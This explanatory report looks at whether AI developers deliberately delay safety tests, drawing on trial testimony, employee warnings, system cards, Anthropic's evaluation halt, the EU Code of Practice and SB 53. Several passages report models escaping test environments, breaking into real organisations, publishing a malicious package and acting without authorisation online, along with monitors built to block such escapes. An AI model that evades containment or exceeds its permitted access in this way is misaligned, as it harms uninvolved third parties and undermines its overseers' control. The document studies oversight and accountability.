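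Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, Molo asked an expert witness, the law professor David Schizer, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was not there to establish whether the review had taken place.

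An older accusation concerns GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, then a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. The book also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman failed to tell the board. If outside users took part, that test comes closer than the other episodes to putting a model into use before its safety review, though Microsoft ran it and Altman is accused of not informing the board.

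Shivon Zilis, also a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). This is evidence of poor oversight more than of missing tests, because a company can test a product carefully and still fail to tell its board about the launch. Zilis now works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies.

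Harrison Dupré reports no reply from Altman to Murati's account, but some of the other testimony helps him. Murati described her criticism as "completely management related" and said that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive. Toner testified that ChatGPT's safety was not the board's main reason for removing him. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Because those claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose, the verdict does not decide whether Murati's account is accurate.

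The testimony as reported doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped review, since Murati checked the claim and may have prevented that. It also doesn't establish what Altman believed. He might have told Murati the same thing if he had misunderstood a conversation with his lawyers, and Kwon's reported confusion is consistent with either a mistake or a lie.

A review brings test results to the people who decide on a release, though it is not itself a test. If Altman knew that the lawyers had cleared nothing, his conduct would be worse than approving a short testing window, because he would have been misleading a colleague to get a model past the people meant to check it. That would be at least knowing delay. It would be avoidant delay only if he also expected an unwelcome verdict. He might only have wanted to save the weeks that a review takes, and there is no reported testimony that he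 thought the board would object.

### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

In September 2026 the New York Times reported, in an article that DT Next republished, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

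The newspaper saw the messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so this part of the account doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The claim that OpenAI added no further security measures comes from the workers themselves, who were not authorised to speak publicly. Two employees also said that staff had been raising similar concerns for months and that the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly. (The Times, as it discloses, is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

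Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it was still improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some AI development. In the article he neither confirms nor disputes the exchange of emails.

The employees mainly alleged that OpenAI tested dangerous models unsafely, rather than that it tested them too little. The executives were in a hurry to finish the tests, and nothing in the article suggests that they wanted to delay any until after a launch.

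Monitoring has some bearing on delay, because the people monitoring a test may also be the ones who notice what the model is doing. If a model reaches the internet during a task and nobody is watching, the company loses a test result as well as control of the model. The article reports that a later review by OpenAI found cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected at the time. If the tests needed the missing monitoring, the executives had narrowed the tests, and they could hardly claim ignorance after reading the emails. But the article doesn't show what monitoring the employees asked for or whether it would have caught the attack on Hugging Face, so their warning may have been about a different problem.

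### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October 2026, after three and a half years, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. His main criticism, quoted in The Indian Express, is that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary.

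Robinson made this accusation under his own name, and probably few people have seen more of OpenAI's launches from the inside. His allegation is broad, however. The passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describe a culture of "unimpeded optimism" in which people expect to solve problems as they come up, but they don't identify a test that OpenAI shortened or a launch it should have delayed.

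Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He thinks this approach has become too dangerous for systems this powerful, and he wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Companies that work this way openly accept that they will discover some faults after release, and he doesn't accuse OpenAI of hiding this.

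OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had recently done both, pausing training in September and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. This is a fair answer to any claim that OpenAI never holds back a launch for safety, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint about the launches that went ahead.

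The essay, as quoted, is too general to support a finding of knowing or careless delay. An investigator could make it much more useful by asking Robinson about each of the 12 reports, including when the tests behind it were finished.

### xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Critics of other developers mostly complain about how little those developers publish. Nolan and Kahn report that critics faulted Meta's safety report on its Llama 4 model for being short and lacking detail. Such a report might reflect limited testing, but it might equally come from a careful team whose employer prefers to say little. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers publish few safety results, which leaves the same doubt on a much larger scale.

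Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a little testimony about xAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher called as a witness by Musk's lawyers, said that xAI probably had an inferior approach to safety, according to Slashdot. Musk admitted on the stand that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to an Ars Technica article carried by TagTeam, *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. His ignorance is embarrassing for the head of an AI company, but neither remark is about a particular test, and Campbell was giving an outsider's opinion of xAI.

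Outsiders learn about a shortened testing schedule when employees talk, either by choice or because a court makes them. Both have happened repeatedly at OpenAI, so the accusations against it don't show that it tests less carefully than its rivals. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to free their staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. Where such agreements hold, a company can cut tests short without outsiders finding out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and one of the company's sharper critics, told the New York Times that OpenAI had very bad security but that other AI companies were not much better.

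### What the accusations rest on

Unnamed sources supplied the original stories about both GPT-4o and o3, but the GPT-4o story is more certain. OpenAI confirmed that testing took a single week, so the only open question is whether a week was enough. METR's statement and the published safety report for o3-mini support parts of the o3 story, but the claim that internal testing became less thorough still depends mainly on the accounts of the eight anonymous people.

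The Gemini case is based on a public fact that Google did not deny. The 2026 warnings and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo are also documented, but the public has seen the employees' emails and Sutskever's memos only through journalists' accounts, and a few quoted words can mislead without the rest of the exchange. Murati's testimony is stronger evidence because she was describing her own conversation and risked prosecution if she lied. Robinson's essay is also first-hand, but it is unsworn and gives an overall judgement of the company.

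None of these cases shows that a developer was trying to avoid a test result. People repeatedly cite a launch date as the motive, and the GPT-4o fallback plan is evidence that OpenAI was not trying to avoid the results. Murati's account comes closest to showing this intent because it describes an attempt to get around a safety check. Proving it would require showing that Altman knew the clearance was false and feared what the reviewers would say.

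## How can deliberate delay be told from ordinary scheduling?

When a developer releases a model without an expected safety test, outsiders usually learn that the test is missing but not why. A manager may have feared the result, or a server may have broken. An investigator can examine each innocent explanation by working out what else would have to be true if it were correct, then checking whether it is.

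### Innocent explanations

Developers often answer complaints about short testing windows, as OpenAI did over o3, by saying that computers now do much of the work. This can be true, as it is for ExploitBench, a benchmark Anthropic uses. A model has to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and a program marks the attempts. Anthropic makes 410 attempts per model, each of which may take up to 12 hours according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The attempts could take 205 days on one machine but only half a day on 410 machines.

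To check whether faster computers explain a shorter testing period, an investigator can compare the list of tests and the number of runs with those for the previous release. If neither has shrunk, faster computers are a good explanation. But if fine-tuning or work by human experts has disappeared from the list, the developer has narrowed its testing as well as speeding it up. The investigator can also check whether anyone ran the old and new methods on the same model to see if they agreed.

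A developer may also skip slow tests because the new model is only a minor update. Anthropic, for instance, may leave out uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, if the model doesn't advance the frontier and the trial is unlikely to change the risk assessment. Judging this reason requires checking how the developer knows the update is minor, since different tests can give different answers. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 built a full exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its stronger Mythos 5. The British AI Security Institute tried both models on simulated networks and found them similarly capable. Anthropic had both results before it released Opus 5. With only the Firefox result, it would have thought Opus 5 was further behind Mythos 5 than the institute did.

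A late change to the model may leave too little time to test the final version. Training logs show when the change happened, and version numbers show which tests came before it. A developer acting in good faith would repeat the tests whose results the change was most likely to affect. For example, extra training on biology papers is a good reason to repeat a virology test, but an adjustment to the model's tone probably isn't.

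Every company has a limited number of virologists and chips, so a shortage of evaluators or computing power is nearly always real. It is more useful to ask how the company allocated what it had. If the safety team waited for machines while the marketing team ran benchmarks for the launch announcement, the company chose to put the announcement ahead of safety testing. Requests for staff and machines usually leave dated records. External evaluators can also say when the developer first contacted them, and if that was a week before launch, the developer helped cause the shortage.

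Finally, a test may be unsafe to run. For example, a model practising cyberattacks could reach the internet and attack strangers. If that is why the developer stopped the test, it should have learned of the danger beforehand and also stopped other work that carried the same danger. A company that cancels a test because the model might get online, but lets the same model go online during training, probably has another reason for cancelling.

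Each of these explanations, if true, accounts for the late test, but not for the decision to release the model without it.

### Signs that separate the cases

A sign is evidence of deliberate delay if it is more common with deliberate delay than with innocent delay. A short testing window is therefore weak evidence, because nearly every developer has short windows.

Departing from a written plan is a better sign of deliberate delay. If a company lists in March the tests that a June model will need, it does so before anyone knows the results, so the list is good evidence of what the company considered necessary. But a careful company with a detailed plan has more to depart from than a company with a vague plan, and a company with no plan can't depart from one at all. Plans also go out of date for good reasons.

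A developer can also rewrite its plan instead of breaking it. Anthropic used to set its threshold for novel weapons at AI that could "significantly help" people seeking them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold is now AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help but judges that they don't meet the new threshold. The change may be right, and it doesn't show that any test was late, but an investigator needs to know which version applied at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes this easier to check because it includes a changelog going back to September 2023.

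Which tests a developer cuts is also evidence of its motive. A company that is short of time would probably cut the longest tests, while a company that fears the results would probably cut the tests most likely to bring bad news. These are often the same tests, as with the fine-tuning that OpenAI allegedly dropped for its newer models. The best evidence comes from cases where they differ. For example, a shortage of time wouldn't explain why a company cancelled a two-hour test on which its last model came close to the threshold but kept a two-week study that every model passes.

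A reason recorded when the company postponed the test is stronger evidence than one given after a journalist called, because the writer didn't yet know what would need defending. But a manager who expects awkward questions can record a respectable reason in advance, so it helps to compare the record with what people did. If a memo blames a shortage of machines, for example, somebody should have asked for more. A missing record is weaker evidence of deliberate delay than it looks, because busy people often settle such things in conversation.

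Once a tester has warned the head of product in writing that a needed test won't finish by launch, nobody can call the missing result an oversight. Management's response to the warning is also evidence, as with OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o. But some employees object to every launch, and a manager may look into a warning and reasonably reject it. An absence of warnings proves little, because staff may have learned to keep quiet.

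A developer that postpones a test but still wants the result will usually set a new date and limit the danger until then, for example by withholding tools that an attacker would need. The new date is evidence of this only if the company assigns people and machines to the test. The safeguards must also address the danger that the test was meant to measure, since a filter on biology questions does not prevent cyberattacks. Many safeguards are on by default, and those are not evidence of the developer's intentions.

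One late test may be due to chance, but chance delays should affect different tests at different times. If the same biology test is late for three models in a row, management must have known by the third launch that it wasn't allowing enough time. This pattern is better evidence of knowing delay than of avoidant delay, because a permanent bottleneck, such as having only one qualified laboratory, would produce it too. Companies that release often will also have more lapses by chance. A company with a 10% chance of missing a test at each launch has a 72% chance of at least one miss in twelve launches (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72).

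People delay a test to avoid its result only if they expect bad news, so an investigator should find out what the company already knew. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, and any developer that does this will have early results. If a company got a worrying result in April and decided in May to postpone the full test, that would be among the strongest evidence of avoidance, provided that the people who postponed it had seen the result. If they say they wanted to fix the model first, they should have postponed the release as well. Reassuring early results make avoidance unlikely, but they also make it easier for managers to convince themselves they can skip a test they need.

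### An example with invented numbers

An investigator can combine several signs by using *likelihood ratios*. A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the delay was deliberate, divided by the probability of seeing it if the delay wasn't. The investigator starts with the odds she gave that the delay was deliberate before she saw the signs, and multiplies them by each ratio.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose she looks at a release with a test missing and starts with odds of 1 to 4 for deliberate delay, which is a probability of 20%. The testing window was short, but that is common to all developers, so its ratio is 1. The company cut the tests most likely to bring bad news, which she thinks is four times as common in deliberate cases. Nobody recorded a reason at the time, which she thinks is three times as common. This gives

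1/4 × 1 × 4 × 3 = 3,

or odds of 3 to 1 in favour of deliberate delay, a probability of 75%.

Suppose there are 500 releases with a safety test missing. Tests were cut selectively in 80% of the deliberate cases and 20% of the others, and no reason was recorded in 60% of the deliberate cases and 20% of the others.

| | Deliberate | Not deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| All releases with a test missing | 100 | 400 |
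| Those with selective cuts | 80 | 80 |
| Those with selective cuts and no recorded reason | 48 | 16 |

Of the 64 releases in the bottom row, 48 are deliberate, which is 75%.

The multiplication assumes that the signs are independent within each column. In the right-hand column, this means that innocent teams that made selective cuts are no more likely than other innocent teams to lack a record. That is probably false, because an honest team in a great hurry will skip the paperwork as well as the slow, threatening tests. Suppose that 40% of the innocent teams with selective cuts lack a record, while the figure for all innocent teams is still 20%. The 16 in the table becomes 32, and the probability of deliberate delay falls to 60% (48 out of 80). If 60% of them lack a record, the probability is 50%, the same as from the selective cuts alone. The missing record can also be stronger evidence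 than the multiplication implies, for instance if managers who make selective cuts on purpose take care to write nothing down.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratios. If she had started at 1 to 19, the same signs would have left her at about 39%. Nobody has counted real cases, so any such figure is a guess, and she should treat 75% as a good reason to ask for the company's records. If they contained a reason written down at the time, the ratio for that sign would be 0.5 (40% divided by 80%) instead of 3, and the probability would fall to 33%.

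### An evaluation that ran three days late

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It found the lapse when reviewing its first year under its safety framework, which then called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic wrote that staff had used the extra days to refine the tests, that its models were still far enough from the danger thresholds, and that the risk was minimal.

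This departed from a written plan, but the other signs of deliberate delay are absent or point to an innocent explanation. Anthropic mentions no release during those three days, so it may not have made any decision without the test results. It also disclosed the lapse voluntarily. The main weakness of this evidence is that it all comes from Anthropic, which gave its explanation afterwards. An outsider can't tell whether anyone recorded the reason at the time. Still, because so little was at stake, ordinary scheduling is much more likely than deliberate delay.

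Another lapse in the same disclosure deserves more attention than the three-day delay, because a test that underestimates the model on time is worse than an accurate one three days late. Anthropic found that in some evaluations it might have got slightly better performance out of the model with standard techniques, such as chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several answers.

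Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to make its policy more flexible. It said publicly at the time that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well, which is a sensible reason. But a set of evaluations that takes three months and three days would now be well within the limit, so anyone counting missed deadlines would see an improvement even if the testing had stayed the same.

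### A halt to unsafe tests

Anthropic's halt of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 is harder to classify, because the company released one model the day after the halt began and another the day after it announced that external testing had resumed.

Anthropic explained the halt a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing the records of 141,006 runs of its own tests and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. In one of them, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic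 had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The claim that the tests were unsafe is well supported. Anthropic stopped every cyber evaluation on the day it found signs of the danger, whatever result each was likely to give. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, which a company in a hurry would have wanted to continue. Meanwhile, its engineers built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for another way in. Internal tests restarted after a brief pause. Reuters reported on 31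 August that the external pause lasted "several weeks".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026). It seems to have been the only new Claude model released during the halt, since Anthropic was still calling it "our last model release" in September. The system card published that day included results from five cyber benchmarks and from the British institute's simulated attacks, so the halt doesn't appear to have left Opus 5 without a planned test. However, the institute had tested an earlier version of the model.

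It is still fair to ask whether anyone proposed holding Opus 5 back while the team read the transcripts. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally available models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but it later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. If Opus 5 lacked a test it needed, it was most likely one that nobody had yet thought to design, so Anthropic could not have deliberately delayed it.

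On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Some of the preparation probably fell within the halt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company has released, but its cyber chapter covers fewer kinds of test than the chapter on Opus 5 did.

| Cybersecurity test | Opus 5, 24 July | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September |
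|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, run by Anthropic | results given | results given |
| CyScenarioBench, designed by Irregular | results given | absent |
| Simulated network attacks, run by the British institute | results given | absent |
| Attacks on the safeguards by outside firms | results given | results given |

The two missing tests, CyScenarioBench and the institute's simulations, require a model to link many steps into a complete attack. The four remaining benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it. The difference matters for Anthropic's own risk tiers, because a model reaches the higher tier when it can carry out cyber operations completely and autonomously, developing new offensive capabilities as it goes. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier because it had not seen novel offensive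 abilities, but wrote that the model was getting closer to the higher one. Opus 5, which scores well below Mythos 5.1 on most of the benchmarks, had already reached step 22 of 23 in a simulation that no model had completed, so the missing tests might well have produced unfavorable results for Mythos 5.1.

The halt would have produced much the same pattern as selective cutting, because both tests came from outside organisations and external evaluations stopped for longest. But the halt may not explain every omission. Anthropic ran its part of CyScenarioBench itself, and its internal evaluations restarted sooner. The contents pages of the Opus 5 card also list alignment tests by the British institute, which a halt to cyber evaluations would not obviously have affected, but those of the newer card list nothing by the institute. The institute may have been busy, or cautious after an incident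 it reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic gives no reason in the cyber chapter for leaving out either cyber test.

The interim safeguards count in Anthropic's favour. The general public got Fable 5.1, which on most interfaces passes a request to the older Opus 4.8 if the filters flag it. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that attacked the filters, spent about 74 hours and made over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, already used Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had not yet relaxed that model's cyber safeguards for vetted users. It planned to do so "in the near future". If the missing tests take place before then, they can still inform the decision they matter to most.

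The halt was very probably a justified delay, and there is no evidence that Anthropic feared the results. It is less clear whether the company was justified in releasing the September model without the two tests. That depends on what other evidence it had about complete attacks, and on whether anyone there thought the tests were needed, which a single dated email might settle.

### Where the evidence would come from

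System cards are the easiest place to start, because anyone can compare one with the last and see which tests have disappeared. They are less helpful about when the tests took place. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability that would partly fix this. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society in drafting it.

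Under STREAM, a developer should state how long the relevant teams had to consider the test results before deployment. Any statement meets the minimum, and a rough number earns full credit. In the sample answer, a fictional company finishes its tests by 23 December, gives the team from 1 to 15 January to discuss the results, and releases the model on 25 January, 33 days after the last test. McCaslin and colleagues regard a gap of only hours or days as a sign of a hurried approach. Hurry is too common to show deliberate delay by itself, but there would be more reason to suspect it if a company that usually allows two weeks allowed only two days for one model.

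Several other items in the standard would help to check the innocent explanations for a delay. Developers should name the exact version they tested, which would reveal a late change to the model. They should give the number of runs and the limits on computing resources, which would help to show whether a test was slowed. They should also mention notable disagreements about the results, so a warning might be recorded publicly.

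No item in STREAM's checklist requires a developer to name the tests it planned and then dropped. The closest item is pre-registration, where full credit requires the developer to state whether it told the public or a credible third party in advance how it would interpret the results. In the sample answer, the company sends the British and American institutes a list of the results that would raise its risk rating. If the final report left out a test mentioned in that list, the institutes could ask why. McCaslin and colleagues also say that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not of testing, so a company could earn full credit for honestly reporting that its team had two hours for testing.

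Internal messages, calendars and the software that tracks unfinished tests are the most likely places to find what the people who approved a launch knew. Outsiders rarely see more than a few lines of these records, so investigators should ask for the whole exchange. They should also ask for messages from launches where no test was missing, because "We have to ship on Friday" is weak evidence of deliberate delay if the same manager writes it before every release.

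Whistleblowers can tell investigators which messages to ask for and describe decisions that no one wrote down. They are most useful on narrow questions, such as when the company had planned to run a particular test and who knew that it was unfinished. An employee who worked on another team, or who left before the launch, may have only hearsay.

External evaluators know when they got access, which version they had and what they asked for but didn't get. In the Opus 5 card, for example, the British institute states that it tested early versions of the model and gives the computing budget for each attempt. Evaluators usually can't see whether the developer's own tests finished on time. They also depend on developers for access, so a public complaint from one, such as METR's about its time with o3, is stronger evidence than another's silence.

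An auditor with full access could compare the plan, the test records and the release decision. By examining many launches, an auditor could also measure how often tests slip for innocent reasons and replace some of the guesses in the worked example with real figures. According to The Next Web, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so. Such an audit might not cover the testing schedule unless the trust asked for it.

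## What do laws and company commitments say about when tests must be done?

The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, both require a developer to have certain things ready when it releases a model. Neither law sets a minimum length for safety tests, and the developer has to work out when testing must start. Independent experts drafted the EU's detailed rules after rounds of comment from developers and others, while under SB 53 each developer writes its own rules and has to follow them.

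| Rule | What must exist by release | Length of testing | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | a full risk assessment and a Model Report, or at least an interim one | adequate time, with 20 business days as an example | the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | the developer's published framework and a report on the model | whatever the framework promises | California's attorney general |
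| A company promise with no law behind it | whatever the company promised | whatever the company promised | usually nobody outside the company |

### What Europe requires before release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce their dangers. These are the most capable models, whose dangers could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice covers these models. In an accompanying statement, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

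Article 55 is brief, and most of the detail about timing is in the voluntary Code. The Code states at the start that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a company that signs could still face enforcement. A company that hasn't signed still has to meet Article 55 in some other way.

A signatory has to finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. In the framework, the company names and justifies the points at which it will run lighter tests, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger tier its models have reached so far. These estimates make it harder for the company to blame a missing test on surprise. For example, a company that forecast in January that its summer model would reach the next tier for biological weapons should have booked virologists to test it long before the launch.

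The signatory must then finish a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and may release it only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin for weak tests, including tests that did not reveal everything the model can do. A developer that skips fine-tuning, as OpenAI allegedly did with its newer models, would therefore have to assume that the model is more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

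The requirement that risks be acceptable also applies to developing and using a model, including the developer's own use. This partly meets METR's concern about harm before release, because a signatory that considers a model too risky can't keep using it internally. But the full assessment isn't due until the model goes on the market, so until then a company can base decisions about internal use on the lighter tests alone.

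### Fifteen extra days for the report

Measure 7.7 of the Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It lets the company send the report up to 15 business days late "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". A launch date is therefore an acceptable reason for finishing the report late. The extension applies only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay.

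The interim report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. If anything about the model changes the wider risks from AI, such as a much more efficient way of training, the report must mention it. Only the final version has to include the full test results, the description of the safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators.

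This extension applies only to the report. Measure 7.7 doesn't change the separate rule that a company must complete the full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. A company also couldn't honestly explain why the risks are acceptable if it hadn't yet assessed them.

In practice, though, people who read a Model Report submitted after release might not realise that a test was also finished after release. The hypothetical company released its model on 1 June and finished its cyberattack test on 20 June. If 1 June is a Monday, the full report is due on Monday 22 June, ignoring public holidays, so the company could include the test result. If the risk assessment needed that test, the company has still broken its commitment under the Code.

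The Code requires signatories to describe how they conducted each evaluation but doesn't expressly require the dates. The AI Office could ask for the dates. It could also compare the two versions of the report, since an interim justification that doesn't mention cyberattack results would suggest the company didn't have any.

The Code doesn't define good faith or make clear whether the AI Office must judge it before the launch. A company should qualify if its staff need two weeks to write up finished tests, but not if they need that time to finish the tests, because it would then be using an extension for paperwork to release a model it hasn't fully assessed.

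The deadlines continue after release. A signatory that deliberately changes a model has to finish a new assessment and update its report before putting the new version on the market. If the old justification has weakened for another reason, such as a serious incident or a better testing method, the signatory should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", which is vague enough to allow a good deal of delay.

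Signatories also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it counts as about as safe as an earlier model or safer, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. If that launch slips by three months, the AI Office could be left with an old report on a model still in use, unless the company then updates it.

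### What testers received

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the access and other resources that the developer gave to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators. These resources include time, so the measure seems to require developers to report how many days their testers had.

However, this information goes to the AI Office and not necessarily to the public. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A published summary might not help a journalist check a claim about a one-week testing window.

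A developer can also arrange for outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what they received. An evaluator that had too little time could then report this without complaining in public about a company it depends on for access. The developer decides whether to use this arrangement, so those that give evaluators too little time may be the least likely to use it.

Outside testing is the default under the Code, with two exceptions. One is for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model. The other, in Appendix 3.5, is for developers that looked for qualified evaluators early, promptly notified those they identified, and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that relies on this second exception has to treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it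 judges the risks, and justify the exception in the Model Report.

A developer that follows the examples for the search and then the tests would need 40 business days, or eight weeks. It therefore couldn't start looking for evaluators two weeks before launch and then claim that none were available.

It is harder to say what should happen if a qualified evaluator is willing to do the work but can't finish by the launch date. The Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate time, and a company that found someone suitable but refused to wait has not really failed in its search, although it might argue that it had failed to appoint anyone.

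Some outside testing also takes place after release. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators might run a test that the developer left out, and the developer's disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This makes it harder to hide an omitted test, though people are already using the model by then.

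### Records of the decision

Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The signatory must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to postpone a needed test is surely a key decision.

The company doesn't have to keep the record of its decisions in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. It could therefore write its account of a May postponement the following spring, with a lawyer's help. The ten-year period comes before this duty in the text and doesn't clearly apply to it. To learn why the company postponed the test, an investigator would still need the original messages.

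Signatories also have to review their frameworks at least once every 12 months after release, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework or their adherence to it is failing. The review must list every time the company failed to follow the framework and give the reasons. The list should include lapses like the one Anthropic disclosed, when it finished one set of evaluations three days late. A series of late biology tests would be much easier to spot in these lists than in separate system cards.

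The AI Office will need enough people to read all this. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised the existing staff but said they were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. A small team could check that a Model Report had arrived on time, but checking that a company had finished its tests before launch would mean going through the results and asking for records.

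### California's law and the Midas Project

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new model before or with its release, and they may not make misleading statements about their compliance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is.

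The law requires a developer to do what its own framework promises, so a late test can break the law only if the framework makes clear when the test is due. Releasing a model without a biology test would break the law if the company had promised one before every release, but probably not if it had promised only to test "regularly". The more careful company therefore takes the greater legal risk, which gives every developer a reason to promise less.

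The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies may choose whatever rules they like, as long as they follow them.

The Midas Project made its first accusation in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

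OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. However, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests, which measure something related.

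The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The dispute is mainly about safeguards, but it depends on a test that OpenAI didn't yet have. If the company may leave out a safeguard because a model lacks some ability, it needs a reliable way to detect that ability, and it admits that its proxies aren't reliable enough. OpenAI's reading of the framework may still be correct, but it would be more convincing if the company had published that reading before it had a model whose release depended on it.

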